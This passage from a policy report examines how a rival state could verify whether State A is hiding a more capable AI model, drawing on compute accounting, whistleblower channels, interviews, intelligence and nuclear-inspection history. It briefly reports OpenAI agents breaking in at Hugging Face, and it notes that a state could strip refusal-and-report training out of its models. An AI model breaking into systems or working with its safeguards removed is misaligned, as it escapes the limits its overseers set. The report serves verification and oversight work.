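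The finished model can also do more if State A uses more compute to run it. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs 25 chips, 200,000 chips could run 8,000 copies, though they couldn't train anything at the same time. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of abstract reasoning. The model scored 75.7% in the lower-compute setup and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. A government might consider a gain like that worth the extra compute for a few important targets.

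Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that ever-higher spending per task probably doesn't explain most recent gains. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December which suggests that some models benefit more than others from using extra compute to write longer answers. METR presents this only as a hypothesis that could explain why capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss curve. If it is right, a new model with excellent pretraining could score no better than expected until its developers teach it to use longer answers well, so the rival should be wary of treating a modest early score as the model's limit.

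### Would a covert project keep up?

Over several years, a covert project in State A would also have to keep pace with companies that have many more chips, and forecasters disagree about whether it could.

*AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that a hidden model would fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports its estimate that a project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gain a decisive advantage. In the relevant branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the paper as concluding that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

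Critics find this hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, which makes nearly all research public. The scenario's pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so one critic asked why a covert project that can read everyone else's results would need over ten years to do one year's work. The authors reply that their plan deliberately slows the development of new algorithms and gets most of its progress from larger training runs, which a covert project can't copy. They add that some advances don't spread easily, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or software written for particular chips.

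How long the project takes depends heavily on how much research slows down when compute is scarce. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power λ. The covert project has 1/200 of the compute that the open projects use for research, so repeating one year of their work would take it 200^λ years:

| λ | Time to repeat one year of open research |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years |
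| 0.25 | Just under 4 years |

This is much cruder than the paper's model, but it shows which assumptions the paper's conclusion depends on. The answer exceeds ten years only if λ is above about 0.43 and the project gets little help from published work. The critics assume that it gets a great deal of help, because methods developed on huge clusters still work on 500,000 chips and a published description is enough to reproduce them.

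Recent evidence favours the critics in the short run. As backslashN notes, Plan A treats published algorithms as safe because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be under inspection. But 500,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under six days, and Anthropic has built frontier models with less than that. Patel and Han's study used only public methods and data, so a covert project could have had the full 44-fold gain without doing any of the research.

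The authors' case is stronger over a decade. If open projects reach runs of 10^30 FLOP, some of the methods they discover may be of little use to a project limited to a thousandth of that compute. But the case depends on the open projects continuing to grow. In the scenario, they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and a covert project could then catch up. The authors expect better detection methods to have found any such project by 2040.

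The ten-year figure is a poor guide here because State A's situation differs from the scenario. Its companies have not published their best methods, but its government can ask for them. No agreement limits progress in algorithms. The rival also wants to know whether State A now has a model somewhat better than those it declares, which would take far less time to build than superintelligence.

State A's declared companies still have an advantage over its hidden project. They use 864 million chip-hours a month to train listed models, six times what 200,000 hidden chips could provide. To stay ahead of them, the project would have to keep copying their new models and methods.

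### A range for State A

To turn all this into a lead in months, the rival needs to know how much compute went into State A's best declared model. Suppose it was 10^27 FLOP. The rival can then compare the two models by effective compute, which is FLOP adjusted for the quality of the methods. If R is the hidden model's effective compute divided by the declared model's, and g is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year, the hidden model's lead is

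12 × ln R ÷ ln g months.

Fourfold growth in training compute, multiplied by an efficiency gain of between 1.9 and 10, gives a g of about 7.6 to 40. The result for five possible projects is:

| Hidden project | R | Position relative to the declared model |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips, from scratch, with year-old methods | 0.06 to 0.33 | 7 to 9 months behind |
| 200,000 chips, from scratch, with current methods | 0.62 | 2 to 3 months behind |
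| 500,000 chips, from scratch, with current methods | 1.6 | 1 to 3 months ahead |
| 200,000 chips, starting from the declared weights | 1.6 | 2 to 3 months ahead |
| 500,000 chips, starting from the declared weights | 2.6 | 3 to 6 months ahead |

State A has little reason to hide a model worse than its declared one, and it can avoid ending up with one by starting from the declared weights. The hidden model could therefore reasonably be anywhere from equal to the declared model to about six months ahead of it, and the best single guess is two or three months ahead. At the current pace, that range corresponds to time horizons of 27 to 86 hours. The lead could reach eight months if State A trained with 8-bit numbers on all 500,000 chips.

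The estimate is sensitive to the declared model's own compute. If State A built it with only 10^26 FLOP, adding 6 × 10^26 would multiply the total by seven, and the formula would put the hidden model 6 to 12 months ahead. That lead may be too high, because a company with millions of chips would presumably have used more of them if more training had helped that much. Even so, the rival should ask State A to list the FLOP used for each model family, since the sample clause requires it to name families above the threshold but not to say how far above it they are.

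Two possibilities fall outside the range. If State A has stolen a stronger model, the rival should start its estimate from that model's capability. If State A's engineers have found a training method as important as reinforcement learning was for o3, the lead could exceed a year without any unusual use of chips. Compute accounting can't rule out either possibility, so six months is an upper estimate only for a project that uses known methods and State A's own models.

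The rival should redo the estimate at least every three months. In that time the hidden chips could complete another run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and if efficiency is improving tenfold each year, each FLOP would achieve 1.8 times as much by the end of it. A theft of weights, a newly published training method or another sudden break in a company's loss curve would be a reason to redo the estimate at once.

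## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

If State A has stolen a stronger model or found a much better training method, people who worked on the hidden model would probably know. They might also know its score. An engineer who ran the tests could tell the rival the exact figure, which would replace its range of 27 to 86 hours.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are keeping to limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Koopmanschap and Barten see whistleblower programmes as a complement to searching for buildings. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could start both within a year.

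### Who would know what

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employee who could expose a violation. Adapted to State A's hidden model, the list looks like this:

| Insider | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on the model | Training method, starting weights, rough capability | Whether State A declared the model |
| Tester | Score and test conditions | Where the chips are |
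| Data-centre technician or guard | Location, number of machines | What the machines are training |
| Supplier or finance clerk | Purchases, front companies | What the purchases are for |
| Senior official | The order to hide the model | Technical details |

An insider can hold decisive evidence without knowing it. A technician at a secret site may assume that the government has declared the site, and a tester may never have heard of the 32-hour ceiling. So a good reporting channel has to show insiders what State A has claimed, as well as take their reports.

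### A channel that insiders can use

Encrypted messages give a whistleblower little protection if the security service has a camera behind their desk and control of their laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that insiders report in person, at a building near their employer's offices that the verifier keeps secure. The company would have to send its relevant employees there at regular intervals, and every visit would last equally long, so someone watching the door couldn't tell who had reported a secret model and who had nothing to say. If State A had 2,000 relevant employees and each made two half-hour visits a year, the meetings would take 2,000 hours, about one interviewer's working year.

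During the visit, the employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Baker and colleagues suggest using a personal computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen or keyboard. The verifier may take a hash of the text to confirm that State A showed the employee the same declaration it gave the rival. A tester might read that no model had a time horizon above 32 hours on 1 March, and say that this is false.

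The two states agree beforehand on what an insider may disclose. A sensible list for State A would include the existence of an unlisted model, its score, its approximate training compute, the site, and any attempt to deceive inspectors. It would exclude weights, code and training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, similarly lets insiders report secret training runs, undeclared clusters and new chips diverted from monitoring. State A can also ask its employees afterwards what the verifier asked them, so it would soon learn if the verifier was seeking trade secrets.

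State A might keep people who know too much off the visiting list, or send impostors. The verifier can compare the list with research papers and social media, and can ask visitors about their jobs to check that they know what they should. Any impostor would also become a potential whistleblower. But a secret military project wouldn't send anyone, so the verifier would depend on people connected to it, such as suppliers, or former colleagues who noticed that a dozen good engineers had left without saying where they were going. Some kinds of specialist are so few that the verifier could approach them one by one. A researcher whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and State A would probably need such people to defeat any checks built into chips.

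### Protection and reward

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57–67% of its cases, which date from 1978 to 2020. About half of the whistleblowers suffered career damage, and at least four received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed silent, and the rival can't use it to estimate what share of insiders would speak.

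At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That is fast for fraud, but AI time horizons grow tenfold in a year at the pace METR has measured, so a report that arrives after 12 months may describe a model that State A has already replaced.

Money played a part in only 27% of the cases, but few of the whistleblowers had any prospect of an official reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips bring in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the example of three whistleblowers who shared $83 million of the $415 million that Merrill Lynch paid in 2016 for misusing customers' money. A rival state can't easily fine State A, so the two governments would have to put reward money into a fund in advance. The rewards would need to be large, given what AI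 staff can be offered. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Large rewards attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Paying only for tips that investigators confirm removes most of the profit in lying, but someone still has to read every tip. The reward should be smaller than the penalty, or an offender and a whistleblower could profit by staging a violation and splitting the money.

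An insider in a covert state project needs safety more than employment rights. Scher suggests extending asylum to the whistleblower's family, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for people facing threats of violence, and the American S visa, which admits foreigners who help with criminal cases.

Existing AI law offers whistleblowers much less. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it pays no rewards. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. Employees have to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include foreign governments or independent evaluators such as METR.

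A dispute at OpenAI shows that people who talk to an evaluator can be in an uncertain position. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said on 9 October 2026 it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests, and their letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

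OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to decide who is right. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A written list of permitted disclosures would help in such cases, because employer and employee would at least be arguing about the same rule.

### Telling a rival is usually a crime

In most countries, an engineer who tells a foreign government about their own state's secret military model is committing espionage. American law allows life imprisonment, and in some cases the death penalty, for passing on defence secrets. Chinese law also allows the death penalty in the gravest cases. Disclosing commercial secrets is only a little safer, since the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing them to benefit a foreign government.

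Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, argued in the 1990s that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every state to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations. A capability declaration needs a narrower version of this rule. Before the first declaration, each state would pass a law allowing anyone who reasonably believed the declaration was false to report the agreed facts to a named office. The law would not protect reports about a classified model less capable than the declared systems, because such a model would not make the declaration false.

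The choice of office matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to speak:

| Who receives the report | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A national office in State A | Can lawfully hear classified details | The officials who hid the model may control it |
| A joint body of both states | The rival learns of the report directly | Insiders may fear the members from State A, and State A may suspect the others of spying |
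| A neutral office run by third countries | Neither state controls the file | Takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service |

A national office is good enough when a company has deceived its government, and it is the easiest kind to create. If the government itself is hiding the model, a neutral office looks clearly better. It could tell the rival only that an insider with suitable access had reported a model above the ceiling, without naming the insider. It would need the same legal protection as an embassy, so that State A's police couldn't enter and take the files. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to do the interviews.

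A government that breaks its promise to the rival may also break its promise to whistleblowers, by charging them under some other law. Public orders from its leaders would make this more awkward. Scher suggests that leaders declare it a serious offence to take part in a covert project, even on a superior's orders. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled nearly 700 pages. Schlesinger was new to the job and wanted to know about such activities, whereas a leader who had approved the hidden model would have little reason to give such an order. The rival might notice if the leader refused.

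### How likely is a report?

If each of n insiders has the same yearly chance p of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If p is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders comes forward is about 26% in one year and 59% in three. With 30 insiders, it is 3% in one year. A few hundred insiders is a realistic number for a frontier model so far. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres.

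Unfortunately, insiders don't decide independently. They work under the same security service, hear the same justification for the secrecy, and see what happens to the first colleague who complains. State A would also choose them for their loyalty. To see the effect, suppose the rival doesn't know what kind of project it faces. With even odds, the yearly chance per insider is either 0.01%, in a tightly run project, or 0.19%, in a loosely run one. The average is still 0.1%, but the results for 300 insiders change:

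| Years | All insiders at 0.1% | Tight project | Loose project | Rival's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3% | 43% | 23% |
| 3 | 59% | 9% | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 95% | 26% | 99.7% | 63% |

A tight project would have a 37% chance of staying secret for ten years, although the simple formula suggests that ten years of silence nearly rules out a secret project. Any project that stays secret for several years is also likely to be a tight one, so the rival learns less from each further year without a report.

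Automation will make this worse. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement comes into force. A project that once needed 300 people might then need 30. Some people would remain, including the officials who ordered the project and the staff who run its buildings. If State A spread 200,000 chips over 20 sites with 30 workers at each, the formula would give a 45% chance that at least one of these 600 people reports within a year, though most of them could report only that their building is full of servers.

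Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. State A could remove that training from the models it uses in secret. The people who did this could also report it, but a loyal team of three or four might be enough.

### What past secret programmes suggest

Nobody has measured p for a secret AI project, and the weapons programmes of the twentieth century give very different answers.

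The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many at institutes that claimed to develop vaccines and other civilian products. Western agencies had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western agencies still badly underestimated the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a more senior manager, reached the United States in 1992 and described much more of it.

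Suppose that 3,000 people understood what the programme was for, and that Pasechnik was the only one to reveal it in 16 years. Then p was about 0.002% a year, and a project with 300 such insiders would have a 0.6% chance of exposure each year. This estimate of p is crude because the 3,000 is a guess, but it is about 50 times lower than the 0.1% used above.

The Manhattan Project leaked much faster. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000 people and describes the FBI's background checks on them. Despite these checks, by the time the plutonium bomb was first tested in July 1945, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, among others, had told Soviet intelligence how it worked. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly out of conviction.

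AI researchers may resemble the Los Alamos physicists more than the Soviet biologists. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, writes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their AI work, partly because it may be dangerous. Mulligan thinks some would care little for an appeal to beat China but might help a country they trusted to develop AI carefully. MIRI's draft treaty relies on a similar hope that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building. That seems plausible of today's researchers as a group, but State A can choose the 30 who worry least for a secret project.

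A single insider can still reveal a lot. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published the story in October 1986. Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence led experts to estimate that it had 100 to 200, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Similarly, a rival that already suspects State A has a hidden model may learn from an insider how capable it is. Israeli agents seized Vanunu in Rome before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

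Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes when he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq had admitted a month earlier that it had made biological agents, but denied putting them in weapons. After Kamel left, the government admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and led UN inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored more than half a million pages of documents. Officials didn't know how much Kamel would reveal, so his departure alone made them disclose more. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February, and relatives killed him within days.

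### Interviews

Inspectors can also question people who haven't volunteered anything. They might ask ten engineers separately which models they worked on in February, when each training run ended and which checkpoint it started from, then compare the answers with each other and with the chip logs. The engineers could all agree to deny that a model exists, but it would be harder for them to agree on every detail of the work they supposedly did instead.

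The conditions of an interview affect what people say. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview a site's staff, but in the presence of the inspected state's representatives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety. These were difficult to arrange in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. None left the country for an interview. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the other 28 were hiding weapons or were simply afraid of their government.

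Mulligan mentions an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse elsewhere. If it kept that accuracy with 1,000 employees, ten of whom were lying about a hidden model, it would flag about ten liars and 20 honest people. Those results could help in choosing whom to interview again, and Scher thinks even unreliable signals might help with that, but they would be useless as proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

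An easier supplement is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that their company has no undeclared project. Scher admits this would not work against a highly competent violator, so it is probably more useful against a careless company than a determined state.

### What intelligence agencies can find

States can spy on each other's AI programs without consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. They recommend leaving espionage to states, because an international body with its own spies would create new risks for its members. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START forbid each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Those clauses have never protected human spies, whom states arrest when they can.

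| Source | What it might show | How State A could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents | Intentions, scores, the order to hide a model | Small teams, surveillance, double agents |
| Intercepted calls and messages | Who works with whom, and roughly on what | Couriers, fake traffic |
| Access to computers | Test logs, chip schedules, perhaps the weights | Isolated networks, planted files |
| Purchases and payments | Chips, transformers, rented computing | Shell companies, domestic suppliers |
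| Hiring and travel | Experts who leave their usual jobs | Keeping them on a company's books |
| Publications | New methods, unexplained results | Silence |

AI makes several of these sources less reliable. Mulligan imagines a state that produces ten convincing fake phone calls for each real one. An eavesdropper would learn little, but a human agent could say which call was real even without knowing what the callers discussed. Agents are also harder to meet, because cameras and pattern recognition can pick out an officer's unusual movements. An officer without basic training in AI may also hear something important at a dinner and not recognise it.

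Breaking into State A's computers could give the rival the most direct evidence, such as the test log. It is also the most provocative method, because an intruder who can read a model's score may also be able to copy its weights. If State A found the intrusion, it would have good reason to assume theft, and the attempt to check its declaration could start a crisis.

Purchases and hiring are weaker evidence of capability but are harder to hide completely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests having banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with suspected money laundering. Scher proposes watching for chip rentals and recruitment, and running sting operations. In a sting, an investigator pretends to represent a covert project and sees which researchers would join it or which chip owners would rent or sell to it. State A's own police would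 have to run any sting inside the country, so it could only catch projects that the government isn't behind.

A halt in publications can also suggest secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign is less useful for AI because many leading companies already keep their methods secret, but if a university group suddenly stopped publishing, it would still be worth asking why. A company may also reveal a model by boasting about it, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

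### Three finds

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Some plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can work out when it was separated. Samples that inspectors took at the site indicated several operations over different years. American satellite images also suggested that North Korea was hiding two waste sites. The IAEA asked to inspect them, but North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false but never established how much plutonium was missing.

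In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. The source of the group's information is still disputed. Some analysts suspect a foreign intelligence agency, which could have used the group to publicise the site without revealing its own sources. Under the rules that then applied, Iran didn't have to give the IAEA the plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so an unfinished, undeclared plant didn't prove a violation. State A could make a similar excuse about an unfinished training run if the sample clause didn't require it to list runs still under way.

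The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in September 2009. American officials said they had been watching it for several years. They had waited until they were confident of its purpose. Iran told the IAEA about the plant only days before the announcement, apparently after learning that it had been discovered. A plant takes years to build, so the three governments lost little by waiting. A hidden model with an 86-hour horizon might be obsolete before analysts were as confident about it.

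### A false alarm

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British leaders said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

Several kinds of source had failed at once. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. American analysts worked mainly from German accounts of what he had said, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the Security Council. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented it. Analysts also misread procurement evidence. The CIA thought that thousands of aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. American officials praised Kamel's defection as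 proof of what insiders could reveal, but left out that he had also told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

A rival could easily repeat these mistakes with State A. A large order for electrical transformers might be for a smelter rather than a data center. An engineer who wants asylum and a reward has a motive to describe a model that doesn't exist, and Mulligan warns that language models now make such stories easier to invent and keep consistent. One liar can also be the source of many reports, as Curveball was of about a hundred, which made the evidence look much broader than it was. A rival that receives five reports about a hidden model has to find out how many people they came from before weighing them alongside the evidence from chips.

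### Evidence that a state can't show

Even when its intelligence is correct, the rival may be unable to use it openly. Suppose an official tells the rival that State A's hidden model has a time horizon of 86 hours, and only six people have seen that figure. If the rival quotes it, State A can narrow the leak to those six. State A might even have given each of them a slightly different number, so that the quotation would identify the source. The rival would then lose its access, and the official could be severely punished. Using information from intercepts or computer intrusions carries a similar risk, because State A can change its codes or disconnect a network as soon as it learns that someone is listening.

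Keeping the evidence secret also has drawbacks. After the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons, other countries may not accept an accusation on trust, and State A can say that its rival invented it. An honest state can't clear itself either, because it can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen and its denial will sound the same as a false one.

The rival can avoid some of this by using intelligence only to decide where to look. It could request inspections at five sites when it suspects only one, though that would quickly use up a limit of two challenges a year. It could also search for evidence it doesn't mind revealing, such as a commercial satellite image of a building that an agent had already described. And it could say that a model exceeds the 32-hour ceiling without giving the exact score.

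Showing the evidence to a neutral body in confidence protects the source less well, because more people see it, but the body can catch the rival's mistakes. In 2002 and 2003 American and British officials said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about a supposed sale by Niger. The agency's experts soon found that they were crude forgeries, with names and titles that didn't match the officials in office at the time. The IAEA reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the war began.

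## Combining the evidence into a judgement

After a year of counting chips, checking logs, listening to insiders and spying, the rival may have found no sign of a hidden model. It then has to decide how strongly this suggests that there isn't one. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of judgement every year about uranium and plutonium.

### The IAEA's broader conclusion

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited regularly. North Korea's false declaration followed a year later. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled the agency's internal discussions: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

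The IAEA's board approved a model text for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

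If a state has accepted both the protocol and a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, quotes the wording in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Inspectors found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities", and so concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The reliability of that conclusion therefore depends on how thoroughly they searched. The agency aims for credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible, as its director general explained in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

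That document gives inspectors three things to look for: declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared activity anywhere else in the state. In State A, these would be missing chips, secret training at listed data centres, and hidden sites.

The agency does not draw the broader conclusion quickly. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that the agency had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the same rules. Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from checking some material, although they had found nothing suspicious. The agency drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities. Like the agency, the rival should be able to say that it doesn't know whether State A's declaration is complete.

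### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October without mentioning the bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its highly enriched uranium. The inspectors wanted more, and obtained the accounts of both enrichment plants, the history of uranium imports, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. They could then work out whether the plant had made more uranium than the government declared. The rules required only five years of records, but many from the mid-1970s had survived. The authorities let inspectors visit every site they asked to see, but withheld some shipping papers to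 protect foreign suppliers.

In September 1992, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* reported no evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete, although the uranium-235 did not balance at either enrichment plant. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert that had two shafts for testing nuclear bombs, but they saw a metal shed with a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear bombs.

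The 1992 report was more misleading than wrong. Technicians had melted down the bombs' uranium and included it in the declared stock, and South Africa never tested a bomb at Vastrap. But the inspectors had examined the uranium without learning what it had been used for, and a reader could easily have taken "no evidence" to mean there had been no weapons programme.

After the announcement, weapons experts joined the team, interviewed staff and compared surviving bomb parts with the log books. By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, and had examined many thousands of records. The gap in the pilot plant's uranium balance had shrunk considerably. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made matched the declaration.

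Some doubts remained. The government had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents the day before de Klerk's announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used, and the balance at the larger plant still didn't add up. South Africa first received the broader conclusion in the agency's 2010 statement. Drawing on experience as an inspector in South Africa, Kelley (2023) argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

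### What carries over to software

Much of the method would work for State A. The rival can account for chips and chip-hours as inspectors accounted for uranium, and check the operators' logs against electricity bills. State A should keep its old training logs, checkpoints and purchase records, even from years when no agreement required them. Storing them costs little, and without them an honest state may be unable to clear itself later.

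But a model, unlike uranium, can be copied. South Africa could melt down a bomb and show inspectors the metal, whereas State A can't prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model. Deleting a model also leaves nothing like the particles that nuclear inspectors collect from dust. And the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, while the compute needed for a model of a given capability keeps falling.

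Time is a further problem. The IAEA took 22 months after South Africa's declaration to reach its 1993 finding. At the pace METR has measured, AI models' time horizons would grow about seventyfold over the same period. The rival has to reach a view within weeks, on much thinner evidence, and revise it often.

### Putting numbers on silence

Bayes' rule shows how much the rival should learn from a year without alarms. The rival multiplies its prior odds that a hidden model exists by the probability of a year without alarms if the model exists, divided by the probability of such a year if it doesn't.

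The numbers here are invented. Suppose the rival begins with a 20% chance that State A has a hidden model, or odds of 1 to 4. If there is one, the chip count would raise an alarm within a year with 40% probability, work accounting with 50%, insiders with 26%, and intelligence with 30%. If there is no hidden model, each source still gives a false alarm 10% of the time. When all four are silent, and each is independent of the others, the new odds are

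0.25 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.74 × 0.7) ÷ 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.059

which is a chance of about 6%.

This is too optimistic, because a secret project doesn't have to expose itself to all four sources. If State A trains the model at a hidden site, the logs from its declared data centres will look the same as if the project didn't exist. Work accounting can then produce only false alarms, so its silence tells the rival nothing. With the other three sources, the odds are

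0.25 × (0.6 × 0.74 × 0.7) ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 0.107

and the chance is about 10%.

The sources aren't really independent either. A government careful enough to choose loyal staff will probably also buy its chips discreetly and avoid discussing its plans by phone. Suppose half of all concealers are so careful that they set off no more alarms than an honest state, while the careless half set off an alarm from the chip count 70% of the time, from insiders 42% and from intelligence 50%. The average alarm rates are the same as before, but the chance of a hidden model after a year without alarms is now 12%.

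As with insiders alone, further years of silence would hardly lower the chance that State A is concealing a more capable model. Out of 100 states like State A, 80 are honest, ten are careless concealers and ten are careful ones. Long silence eventually rules out the careless ten but leaves ten careful concealers among the remaining 90 states, so the chance never falls below 11%. To lower it further, the rival needs a source that even careful concealers can't evade.

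| What the rival assumes | Chance of a hidden model after a silent year |
|---|---|
| Four independent sources, all able to see the project | 6% |
| The project is at a hidden site | 10% |
| It is at a hidden site, and half of concealers are careful | 12% |
| Only the chip count is reliable | 14% |

Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. The second row just reaches that level, and the last two rows fall short.

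The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. In the hidden-site calculation, an analyst who began at 50% would end at 30%, and one who began at 5% would end at 2%. They could agree about every piece of evidence and still give their government opposite advice. An analyst should therefore report the starting estimate separately from the effect of the evidence, so that officials can see which of the two they disagree with.

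### The weakest route

The correction for hidden sites is an example of a general rule in Baker and colleagues' work. A state that wants to hide a violation has to get past only one of the checks, and will choose the one least likely to catch it. The whole system is therefore about as likely to detect the violation as that check is.

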